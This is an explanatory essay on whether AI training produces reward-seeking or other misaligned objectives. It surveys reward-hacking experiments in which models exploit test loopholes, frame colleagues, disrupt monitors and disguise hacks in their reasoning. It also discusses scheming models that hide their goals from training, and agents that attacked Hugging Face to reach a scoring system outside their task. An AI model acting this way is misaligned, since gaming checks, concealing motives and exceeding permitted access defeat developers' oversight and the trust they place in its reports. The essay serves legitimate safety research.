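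The first of two main objections is that the argument depends on the learning method. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of Turner's claim, credits the writer Gwern with the view that reward is the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A clear example is the simulated bird that searched for worms, which planned by adding up the rewards it expected from each route, so reward was its goal by construction. Turner's argument was mainly about methods that adjust the probabilities of actions directly, as in the cycle above.

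The other objection is that language models don't fit Turner's assumption that an agent learns about reward only after it has acquired other goals. A language model has already read a great deal about rewards, tests and graders before its reinforcement learning begins. If it sometimes reasons about what a grader will accept and then does well, training can strengthen that reasoning from the start. Turner has since accepted this point and considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't make reward a model's main goal.

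Reward hacking alone does not settle the dispute, because a model that rewrites a test may want the test to pass, the user to be satisfied or the reward to be high. A better experiment would let the model choose between finishing a task for no reward and getting the reward without finishing the task. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic trained a model on tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model changed that code in well under 1% of trials. This is evidence against a strong drive for reward in that model, but only weak evidence about later models that have had far more reinforcement learning.

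### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on the company's own programming tasks during training also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Researchers call this kind of generalisation emergent misalignment.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. The models had to solve hard programming problems and earned most of their reward when their programs passed tests. The researchers left open three loopholes, which let a program return an object that counts as equal to everything, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or alter the file that reported the results.

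The researchers told the models about the loopholes in two ways. In one version, the instructions described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. All four models still learned to use them under most training settings. In the other version, the instructions did not mention the loopholes, but the researchers had first trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles, blog posts and papers that described them. The two Olmo models then learned to cheat, while the two OpenAI models did not.

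The researchers next tested for misbehaviour that training had never rewarded, such as framing a colleague or disrupting a monitoring system. These are the results for the models that learned about the loopholes from documents and then cheated.

| Model and training run | Average over all tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
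| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

To find out how much of this came from cheating, Golechha and colleagues trained other copies in the same way but with the loopholes closed. The larger Olmo model misbehaved significantly more than its copy trained without loopholes. The evidence for the smaller one is weaker despite its higher rates of misbehaviour, because its copy had also begun to misbehave more. Training on the documents alone raised the scores of two of the four models, before any reinforcement learning. In a version that combined documents and instructions, the largest OpenAI model learned to cheat but misbehaved less than before.

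The open models cheated consistently, but their wider misbehaviour was patchy and appeared mostly in one or two tests. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise three loopholes, whereas a greater variety might force it to learn a general strategy of looking for exploits. Their models may also associate cheating with wrongdoing less strongly than Anthropic's do, and so be less likely to generalise from cheating to other bad behaviour. Neither explanation has been tested directly yet.

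A model's written reasoning does not reliably show what it has learned. Some models reasoned as if they were solving the problem and then submitted a hack. In two comparisons, this was more common when training penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour. The models trained with this penalty also showed less misbehaviour beyond the hacking, though the tests may have failed to detect some of it.

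### The same reward with different instructions

If the objective a model learns depends on what accompanies the reward, a developer can change the objective without changing the reward. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, did this by asking for the unwanted behaviour during training. For example, they asked for code that worked only on the given tests, trained the model on such code, and left the request out afterwards. In four settings, the model learned less of the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the useful skills. Requests that produced more of the behaviour before training were better at preventing the model from learning it.

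The likely reason is that a model that cheats against its instructions is rewarded for ignoring them, whereas a model told to cheat is rewarded for following them. In the second case, training can strengthen the habit of following instructions.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this worked in their reinforcement learning too. Models told that hacking was acceptable still learned to hack, but they misbehaved much less elsewhere. Anthropic has since adopted the method and used it in training both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), which cites the company's risk reports.

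Results from other groups differ widely. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time while the training instructions pointed to it, and almost never once the researchers removed those instructions. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), the inoculated model still hacked in 23% to 45% of coding tasks, depending on the test instructions, and lost most of the accuracy that reinforcement learning normally adds. Golechha and colleagues tried six wordings of the inoculation prompt on one model, which learned to hack under all of them. They saw some effect on other misbehaviour, but it was less clear than Anthropic's, and the highest rates of misbehaviour on two tests occurred with inoculation prompts.

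How a model receives the message may matter. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used an inoculation prompt stating that "Reward hacking is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case". It also tried training on synthetic documents and concluded that these do not protect a model from emergent misalignment.

Forbidding reward hacking while continuing to reward it can lead models to conceal it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four models under five wordings of their instructions, which ranged from requesting hacks to prohibiting them. Prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it, and models trained under them often hid or disguised it in their reasoning. One model could identify the tricks as reward hacks when asked, but described its own use of them as a way of preventing reward hacking.

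### The apparent motive in the Hugging Face attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 provide evidence from outside such experiments. OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software flaws, and many of them had been given impossible tasks by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined why they joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

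They used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring system, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever they might find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
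| Resetting the program they were supposed to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and they note that the two motives were often hard to separate. For example, an agent might look for another agent's records to learn how the scorer had judged them.

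This looks more like an interest in scoring well than a memorised trick. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, the answers that were supposed to prove success. They did not simply submit them, because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI had not implemented any such check, so the agents were acting on a mistaken belief about the scorer.

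The agents' interest in their own scores does not fully explain their behaviour. Some ran experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks, in order to give the other agents useful information. Several reasoned that they would be giving up little, since they were unlikely to pass anyway. But an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to make even a small sacrifice. Many agents also recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task, which is evidence against their having misunderstood what the user wanted.

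### The behavioural selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a general way to work out which motives training favours. It treats an AI's behaviour as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations that influence the AI's actions. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen it. The paper defines a motive as a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result. This definition describes behaviour and does not require the network to have a separate goal module.

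To predict how well a motive will do, they draw a chain of causes. For a coding agent, actions affect how many tests pass and how a reward model rates the code. These determine the reward, the reward determines which patterns have influence when the AI is in use, and that influence has further effects on the world. They identify three kinds of motive that can do as well as possible in such a chain:

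- **Fitness-seeking:** the AI wants reward, influence after training or something else closely tied to being selected.
- **Scheming:** the AI wants something that its influence would later help bring about, such as a world with more paperclips, and scores well in training as a means to that end. Hubinger and colleagues had described a similar possibility as deceptive alignment.
- **A kludge:** the AI has a collection of narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, which together produce high-scoring behaviour.

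Whenever the reward is flawed, an AI with the intended motive earns less than the maximum reward. Suppose that one test in ten is faulty and passes only wrong code. An AI that writes the code its developers want scores 9, and one that writes whatever passes scores 10. The two motives may still be hard to tell apart in most of training, but they lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

| Motive | Faulty test in training | Developers offer a high reward for doing harm, to see what the AI does | Likely behaviour in use |
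|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Passes it | Accepts | Does what would earn reward if it were still in training |
| Influence after training | Passes it | Declines, to avoid correction | Behaves well enough to stay in use |
| A distant goal of its own | Passes it | Declines, to avoid correction | Seeks power when it can do so safely |
| A collection of narrow drives | Passes it, if passing tests is one of the drives | Depends on the drives | Depends on the drives |
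| What the developers intend | Fails it | Declines | Does what the developers intend |

Whether training strengthens a motive can also depend on what the AI is able to do. An AI that wants a high number in the log file of its rewards will normally get it by passing tests, so training will strengthen the motive. If the AI can edit the log, it can raise the number that way instead, but this does not raise the reward used in training, so training does not strengthen the motive.

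The model combines selection with how likely each motive was to begin with, much as a person's conclusion depends on both the evidence and their prior beliefs. Suppose, for illustration, that each motive's influence grows in proportion to its reward. If the intended motive starts out 99 times as influential as the drive to pass every test, and they score 9 and 10 respectively, the drive will overtake it after 44 rounds of training. After 20 rounds, the intended motive would still be about 12 times as influential. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that current models do not behave optimally, partly because they never try some of the hacks that would have earned reward.

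Several considerations shift these starting odds in different directions. There are many more possible distant goals than ways of wanting reward, which favours scheming. Going straight for reward takes less reasoning than working out why reward would serve a distant goal, which favours fitness-seeking. Narrow drives take even less reasoning, but they help less in unfamiliar tasks, where a model can use a general interest in scoring well to decide what to do. This matters more often when training is more varied.

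Developers also test models and retrain those that behave badly. This works against an AI that openly takes rewards for harmful acts, but it can favour one that hides its motives well enough to pass the tests.

Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that the model may fail if the order of events in training matters a lot. For example, an AI punished early for one crude hack may never try a subtler version that would have succeeded. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), identifies reflection as the model's most important omission, since an AI that thinks about its own motives may change them. The model is more useful for listing the motives that fit a given kind of training than for predicting which of them a particular AI will have.

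### Telling a wrong objective from a wrong specification

A practical test is to apply the scoring rule to the bad behaviour. If the behaviour scores well, the rule is at fault. If it scores badly, the agent either has learned something other than the rule or is unable to do better. To rule out inability, Shah and colleagues suggest checking whether a little extra training or a change of instructions gets the agent to perform the intended task well.

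| Behaviour | Score under the specified rule | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| o3 copies the answer from the scorer's memory | High | The specification |
| The CoinRun agent runs past the coin | Zero | The learned objective |
| The CoinRun agent falls into lava on its way to the coin | Zero | Ability |
| A model trained on tests with loopholes frames a colleague | None, because no rule covers it | Both |

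The remedies also differ. A better scoring rule would not reward o3's trick. The CoinRun agent's scoring rule was already right, and no other rule would have helped while the coin stayed at the end of every level, so the agent needed levels with the coin in other places.

The distinction is less clear when a model carries a learned cheat into new situations. The loopholes in Golechha and colleagues' tests were errors of specification, but no one rewarded the models for framing a colleague. Training on a faulty rule gave the models an objective that led to behaviour the rule did not cover. Closing the loopholes would prevent this. Inoculation might also prevent it, by changing the instructions to match the rule while keeping the rule the same.

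The boundary also depends on what counts as the specification. If it includes the training levels as well as the reward formula, then always putting the coin in the same place was a mistake in the specification. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward is consistent with either goal, so whether this was an error depends on whether the designer cared about lines or about yellow.

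An agent may also have the right objective but a false belief about what its developers want. Mallen and Shlegeris note that a model rewarded for hard-coding the expected answers to faulty tests might learn to believe that its developers want this, rather than learning to want it. Both kinds of model would behave alike in training, but only the one with the false belief would stop if the developers convincingly explained that they did not want such answers.

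## Whether evolution's record predicts what training will produce

Human evolution is a much larger case than CoinRun and similar experiments, and some researchers use it to predict what will happen as AI systems become more capable. Their argument has two premises:

1. Selection for fitness produced people who do not pursue fitness.
2. Training an AI resembles natural selection in the ways that matter.

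They conclude that trained systems will probably not pursue what their developers trained them for.

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues gave a cautious version of the comparison between evolution and training. In their terms, evolution is a base optimiser, fitness is roughly its base objective, and a human brain is a mesa-optimiser with aims of its own. Plants only follow rules that selection has built into them, but people can also make plans that none of their ancestors made. These plans may serve their own aims at the expense of fitness, as when someone decides not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues called this an "evocative analogy" and did not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

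Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely on the comparison much more heavily in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, explains it using squirrels. A squirrel that stored nuts to pass on its genes would have to understand winter, food and mating. An urge to bury nuts is far simpler, so it evolved first, even though a few studies suggest that squirrels leave more than 70% of what they bury unrecovered.

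Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights in small steps to improve its score. For example, a language model trained on users' ratings may acquire a drive to flatter, because helping people and pleasing them often earned the same rating. They think a far more capable AI would have a messy mix of such drives and pursue something people would find pointless, with human extinction as a side effect.

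One case is enough to show that selection for one thing can produce an agent that wants another, and even *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an online critique of the book, accepts this. But one case can't show that training will probably have this result, and humans are the only species known to have understood fitness well enough to choose whether to pursue it.

### Whether people pursue fitness

The United Nations estimates that women had about 2.25 children on average in 2024, compared with about 5 in 1950. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. South Korea's figure for 2024 was 0.75, and at that rate 1,000 women would have about 365 daughters, who would together have about 130 daughters.

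Having a small family would not reduce fitness if a few well-supported children eventually produced more descendants than many poorly supported ones. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this in 2012 using records of about 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and their descendants. Children from smaller families did better at school and earned more, but their parents still had fewer descendants.

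Soares argues in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that two aims can agree in ordinary life and differ enormously once an agent has the means to take either to an extreme. Human aims may therefore be far from fitness even though many people love children and want some. Sperm banks provide a test. Before they existed, a man who wanted a family and a man who wanted as many genetic children as possible would probably both have married and raised a family. Now the first may stop at two children, while the second would donate wherever he could. *A lot of people want kids*, another page of the supplement, points out that sperm banks have to pay their donors, which they would not need to do if men generally wanted to maximise their fitness, because men would then pay to donate.

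The same page describes a hypothetical treatment that replaces the DNA in a child's cells with other molecules and protects the child from all disease. Yudkowsky and Soares think most parents would accept it, which would mean that they care about their children and not about their genes. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that selection acts on heritable traits, whatever molecule carries them. If the new molecules passed on the same traits, the parents would have lost no fitness. The objection is sound, but it applies only to the hypothetical treatment and not to the evidence from contraception and sperm banks.

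Another reply is that humans are a success by evolution's standard. Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that human intelligence enormously increased the number of people instead of reducing it to zero. He adds that if intelligent species usually turned away from fitness and died out, we should expect to find the ruins of their cities.

Cannell's reply addresses the external criterion rather than the operative objective, which is the subject of the first premise. A species can leave many descendants without its members wanting to, just as the simulated bird with a taste for novelty ate more worms than the bird that valued only worms. But a developer may care more about an AI's results than its reasons, so the reply does weaken the step from "people do not pursue fitness" to "trained AI will be disastrous".

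It is hard to judge how much this weakens that step. The contraceptive pill has been on sale only since 1960, which is two or three generations. The absence of ruins is weak evidence too, because no other species on Earth is known to have built a civilisation that could have failed. Birth rates might also recover if the wish for children is partly heritable, because people who have it would leave more descendants. Today's low fertility would then be a case of evolutionary lag.

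The first premise therefore holds, but there is a reason to infer less from it. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* recounts Yudkowsky's own observation that the human genome contains no concept of fitness and that people took thousands of years to develop one. Selection can act only on differences between individuals, and no early human could have wanted fitness, because nobody had thought of it yet. A language model, by contrast, can define fitness and describe in detail what its developers want.

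A system can understand an aim without having it. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a model can predict what a drunk person will say without becoming drunk. But human evolution cannot show how often training leads a system to act on an aim it understands, because our ancestors never understood what evolution was selecting for.

### Whether training resembles selection

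Mathematically, the two processes have a good deal in common. In a standard formula from quantitative genetics, the average value *z* of a heritable trait changes in each generation by

Δ*z* = *G* × (the slope of ln *W* at *z*),

where *W* is average fitness and *G* is the heritable variance. The moving-optimum model follows this rule. Gradient descent changes each weight by a small constant η times the slope of the training score, so η does the job of *G*. Both processes follow the local slope without looking ahead. *Genes did misalignment first* reports that Oly Sourbut has worked out conditions under which they would produce identical results.

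Selection changes genes, which build a brain that can learn and that finds some things rewarding from birth. Experience then shapes much of the person's behaviour. Training, by contrast, changes the network that produces the behaviour. Quintin Pope and Steven Byrnes, two researchers who have criticised the comparison with evolution, therefore think that training is more like learning within a lifetime. Byrnes explains this parallel in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*.

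| Human case | If training is like natural selection | If training is like learning within a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The training algorithm | The engineers |
| The genome | The network's weights | The code for learning and reward |
| A person's upbringing and experience | What the system learns in use | Training |
| An adult's aims | The trained system's aims | The trained system's aims |

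The last column concerns the gap between what a person's brain finds rewarding and what the person comes to want. People generally grow up to value things they have found rewarding, such as dogs, friends or music. But they do not simply pursue the reward. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure and killed someone they loved. On this comparison, the human record looks less like a complete failure, but it is still not evidence that a learner will adopt its reward as its goal, which fits Turner's argument about reinforcement learning.

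Byrnes does not find his version especially reassuring and expects very difficult inner alignment problems either way. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he imagines evolution as an engineer who chooses people's rewards, giving them taste receptors and innate drives that are sensible for the world they live in, but does not foresee ice cream and video games.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that natural selection and gradient descent differ, and they give figures to compare them. The human genome has about 3 billion units of DNA, each one of four kinds, so it holds about 750 megabytes. Selection can add only a few bits of information to it per generation. Gradient descent computes a separate correction for every weight each time it processes a batch of text. Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up about a thousand times as much space as the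 genome.

They think this difference makes matters worse. Early humans gained by seeming honest and friendly, but a small genome could not hold complete instructions for when to lie, so genes that produced real friendliness were a simpler solution. A network has room for a great many patterns of speech, so it could learn to sound friendly in each situation without developing anything like real friendliness.

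This account of how friendship evolved is speculative, and a network's extra capacity can also support the opposite conclusion. A network has room for a detailed idea of what its developers want, which no genome could encode for an animal. Whether training strengthens this idea or an alternative depends on whether the training examples reward them differently, not on capacity alone.

### Whether designers can correct what they see

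Developers also choose what a system learns from, while nobody makes that choice in natural selection. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* proposes dog breeding as a closer parallel. Breeders chose which dogs had puppies and the conditions they lived in, and most breeds now rarely attack people unprovoked. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI on human feedback, has also called animal breeding a better comparison than natural selection. He thinks people bred for friendliness would probably be friendly in the situations humans now face, although their friendliness might not last if their abilities grew far beyond those of humans today.

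Dogs have never had such abilities, so their good behaviour is no evidence for or against that part of his view. The essay on breeding concedes that very intelligent dogs might want a world full of ideal owners, with little room for actual people.

Breeding and training can only select against faults that show. No animal has hidden its inherited aims from breeders or natural selection, but an AI that understands its training might hide its goal. *Scheming AIs* (2023), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, explains why it matters when an AI gains that understanding. Suppose an AI wants as many gold coins as possible over all time, and training is supposed to make it care only about the present task. A developer offers it one coin now or ten after the task is over. If the AI knows nothing about training, it takes the ten, and training can then correct it. If it understands that taking the ten will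 lead to correction, it may take the single coin and keep its goal.

Developers' ability to inspect and correct a system is therefore an advantage over evolution, but it helps most early in training and with faults that are easy to provoke.

Some writers predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities rise abruptly and its good behaviour does not keep up, as they believe happened with humans and fitness. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* attributes the human jump to culture. For most of the past, nearly everything an individual learned died with them, and abilities grew rapidly once people could pass knowledge on. AI training already keeps what it has learned from one step to the next, so Pope argues that AI will not get a sudden jump from the same source.

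*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because their causes rarely recur exactly. That is a fair objection to treating evolution as no evidence. But given Pope's explanation, the jump in human abilities is still a poor guide to when an AI's abilities will rise, unless someone identifies a cause that the two cases share.

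### Which humans more selection would have favoured

Selection on genes has never had a chance to finish the job that training attempts on networks. Carlsmith suggests imagining that it had acted on whole brains and asking which kind of human more of it would have favoured. The kinds of AI that he compares suggest these candidates:

- People who want descendants for their own sake.
- People who want something that reliably comes with having descendants, such as a large household.
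- People who want something else in the distant future, and have many descendants because this gives them the power to bring it about.

All of them might have ten children, so a census could not tell them apart. The third group corresponds to scheming AIs.

Small steps may not easily turn one kind of motivation into another. Carlsmith doubts that any tiny adjustment to the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family would make him devoted to the far future. But he is wary of this intuition, because people have also doubted that small steps could produce eyes.

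Wanting a result only as a means may also make someone worse at producing it. *Scheming AIs* gives the example of an animal-rights supporter who takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities, and works alongside a man who loves the work. The supporter will probably do the job less well, because compassion affects what he notices and how roughly he handles the animals. Some people overcome this, such as spies who serve a government they despise.

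Carlsmith's best guess is that if training compared AI systems directly, it would favour those that do not scheme, because scheming takes extra reasoning. He thinks scheming is most likely to arise if a system acquires a suitable long-term goal early in training and then protects it. By the same reasoning, long selection on whole brains would tend to favour people who wanted descendants, unless people with another ambition had already learned to produce them.

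In the analogy between evolution and training, fitness corresponds to the training reward. An AI that cared only about reward would be dangerous in its own way, so the fact that humans do not care only about fitness is not, by itself, a reason to worry more about AI.

### Lag in deployed systems

Each of the three causes that make animals' objectives differ from fitness has some counterpart in machines. Evolutionary lag corresponds to using a system in conditions that differ from its training, as when the CoinRun agent ran past the relocated coin. Language models are affected more gradually. In 2021 Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues found that the models got steadily worse at predicting text as the time between their training and the writing of the text increased. However, this decline reflects out-of-date knowledge rather than a wrong objective.

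An evolving population keeps following a moving optimum, so its lag eventually levels off, whereas a model with fixed weights falls further behind until it is retrained. Suppose the best behaviour shifts by 1 unit a month, and the developer closes the gap completely once a year by retraining the model on current data. The gap grows from 0 to 12 units before each retraining, and its average square is 12²/3 = 48. Retraining every six months reduces this to 6²/3 = 12. If the loss is proportional to the square of the gap, as in the moving-optimum model, retraining twice as often cuts the average loss to a quarter.

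Developers can also train for conditions that have not yet arrived, which natural selection cannot do. Moving the coin in a few training levels was a simple example. Another difference between training and evolution is less favourable. A capable model may recognise when its developers are testing it, and so may behave differently after the test, even if nothing else in its surroundings has changed.

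### Variation between training runs

Individual variation corresponds to differences between systems that developers train in the same way. The clearest evidence comes from 2019, when Thomas McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random choices made during this last stage of training. On ordinary test questions, they all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

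Larger models also vary from run to run. In the UK AI Security Institute's reward hacking experiment, two runs of the smaller Olmo model differed widely in how often they framed a colleague.

Whether such differences affect a system's aims depends partly on how training reaches its result. *Scheming AIs* describes work by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who found that some networks behave roughly as though training had drawn random starting weights again and again until a set performed well. If this is generally true, the order in which a network learns things matters little, although the result still depends on luck. Carlsmith guesses that the order matters, as it does in evolution, but considers the question open.

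The comparison with biology no longer holds once a developer releases a system. Mayflies in the same population respond differently to polarised light, and some may avoid the road. A developer usually chooses one trained model and runs many identical copies of it, which can all make the same mistake. The developer can train several models and pick the best, but ordinary tests would not have helped anyone choose between the BERT models, because they all passed equally well.

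### Competition between deployed systems

Nothing inside a single training run closely resembles competition. *Optimisation selective versus predictive* notes that gradient descent has no pool of candidates and rejects none. Selection happens later, when developers choose which version to release, customers choose between products, and companies train new models on the output of successful ones.

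In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users to excess, which is good evidence that selecting for users' approval can favour the wrong behaviour. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that people who tried the new version before release seemed to like it, although some expert testers thought something was slightly off. Users' short-term approval had selected a system that served them badly, much as a cuckoo chick's calls get a warbler to feed it.

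OpenAI withdrew the version within days, but warblers have no such remedy. *The Selfish Machine* argues on similar grounds that competition between AI systems is closer to domestication than to natural selection, because people choose the traits they want and may well choose obedience. This argument holds only while people do the choosing. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision, those best at spreading would become more common regardless of what people wanted.

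### A model of learning under selection

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model what happens when people copy successful agents and discard the rest. Each agent chooses between completing its task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards one of these actions, the same one for every copy. Copies that took the rewarded action multiply, and the others disappear.

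In their main example, the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%. Suppose each successful copy produces two more. If a share *f* of the copies does the task, the group grows by a factor of 2*f* when the environment rewards the task and 2(1 − *f*) when it rewards conduct. Over five typical generations, four of which reward the task, it grows by

2⁵ × *f*⁴ × (1 − *f*).

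| Share of copies that do the task | Chance that one copy earns a reward | Growth over five typical generations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.1 |
| 80% | 68% | 2.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |

A single copy does best by always doing the task, but if every copy in a group did so, the group would disappear the first time the environment rewarded conduct instead. The group grows fastest when the share of copies doing the task matches how often the environment rewards it. This is bet-hedging, as when insect eggs hatch at different times.

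Brennan and colleagues compare three kinds of agent. The kind that always does the task does best in a test environment that rewards only results, but dies out in any environment that sometimes rewards conduct.

Another agent gives the task and the rule fixed weights. Suppose it breaks the rule with probability 1/(1 + e⁵⁻ˢ), where *s* is the value of completing the task. It then breaks the rule about 5% of the time when *s* is 2 and more than 99% of the time when *s* is 10. A valuable enough task outweighs the rule, even in situations where people would never approve of breaking it.

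The last kind learns from experience how often its environment rewards each action in each situation. When people supply the rewards, the authors call this socialization. In a simple version, the agent starts with a count of 1 for each action and adds 1 whenever the environment rewards that action. It chooses each action in proportion to its count. After 100 rewards for conduct and none for the task, it breaks the rule about 1% of the time.

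Later training that rewards only the task can undo this. The agent breaks the rule about 10% of the time after ten such rewards, and half the time after 100. If it had first received 1,000 rewards for conduct, it would have taken 1,000 task rewards before it broke the rule half the time. An agent that remembers only its last 50 rewards breaks the rule half the time after 25 task rewards, however long people had trained it before. A built-in prohibition would prevent this, but the agent could not unlearn it if it turned out to be mistaken.

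The model shows clearly how a system selected for results could fail once conduct matters, and how further training could erode good behaviour. But the best policy for growth in the model is not always good behaviour. In the example, 80% of the copies do the task even when people want them to follow the rule. This improves if the agents can recognise when the rule applies, because the matching then happens separately in each situation, and the best share of copies doing the task is zero where people never reward it.

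The exact result also requires all copies to face the same reward and every failure to be fatal, and few companies select AI agents so harshly. Brennan and colleagues tested their ideas on small neural networks and do not claim that language models learn the same way. They acknowledge that an environment rewarding bad conduct would socialize an agent just as effectively.

### Where researchers stand

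Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's report *'Sock puppets'*. His concern is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the scoring. He considers natural selection a weak comparison, so rejecting the argument from evolution does not answer his concern. The tests in which AI agents cheated support it more directly, but they do not establish his timescale or that cheating will escalate into a takeover.

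Other researchers who take the danger seriously also reject parts of the book's case. Carlsmith criticises one of its central arguments in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He thinks an AI with strange motives could still be safe if it reliably refused to seize power in the situations it actually met, even if its values would not produce a good world if it had unlimited power. He has also pointed out that AI systems learn from human writing and so have human concepts available when their motives form. A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven, because nobody has settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system.

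The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical of the danger itself. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* called catastrophic misalignment the most speculative risk it considered. They expected organisations to give an AI important responsibilities only after it had proved reliable in less important ones, so that a system with badly wrong aims would fail early. The attack on Hugging Face counts against this view, because the agents reached another company's systems during a test, before anyone had decided to trust them with such access. But the attack is also partly consistent with the view, because people discovered the failure and could investigate it before the agents had any larger role.
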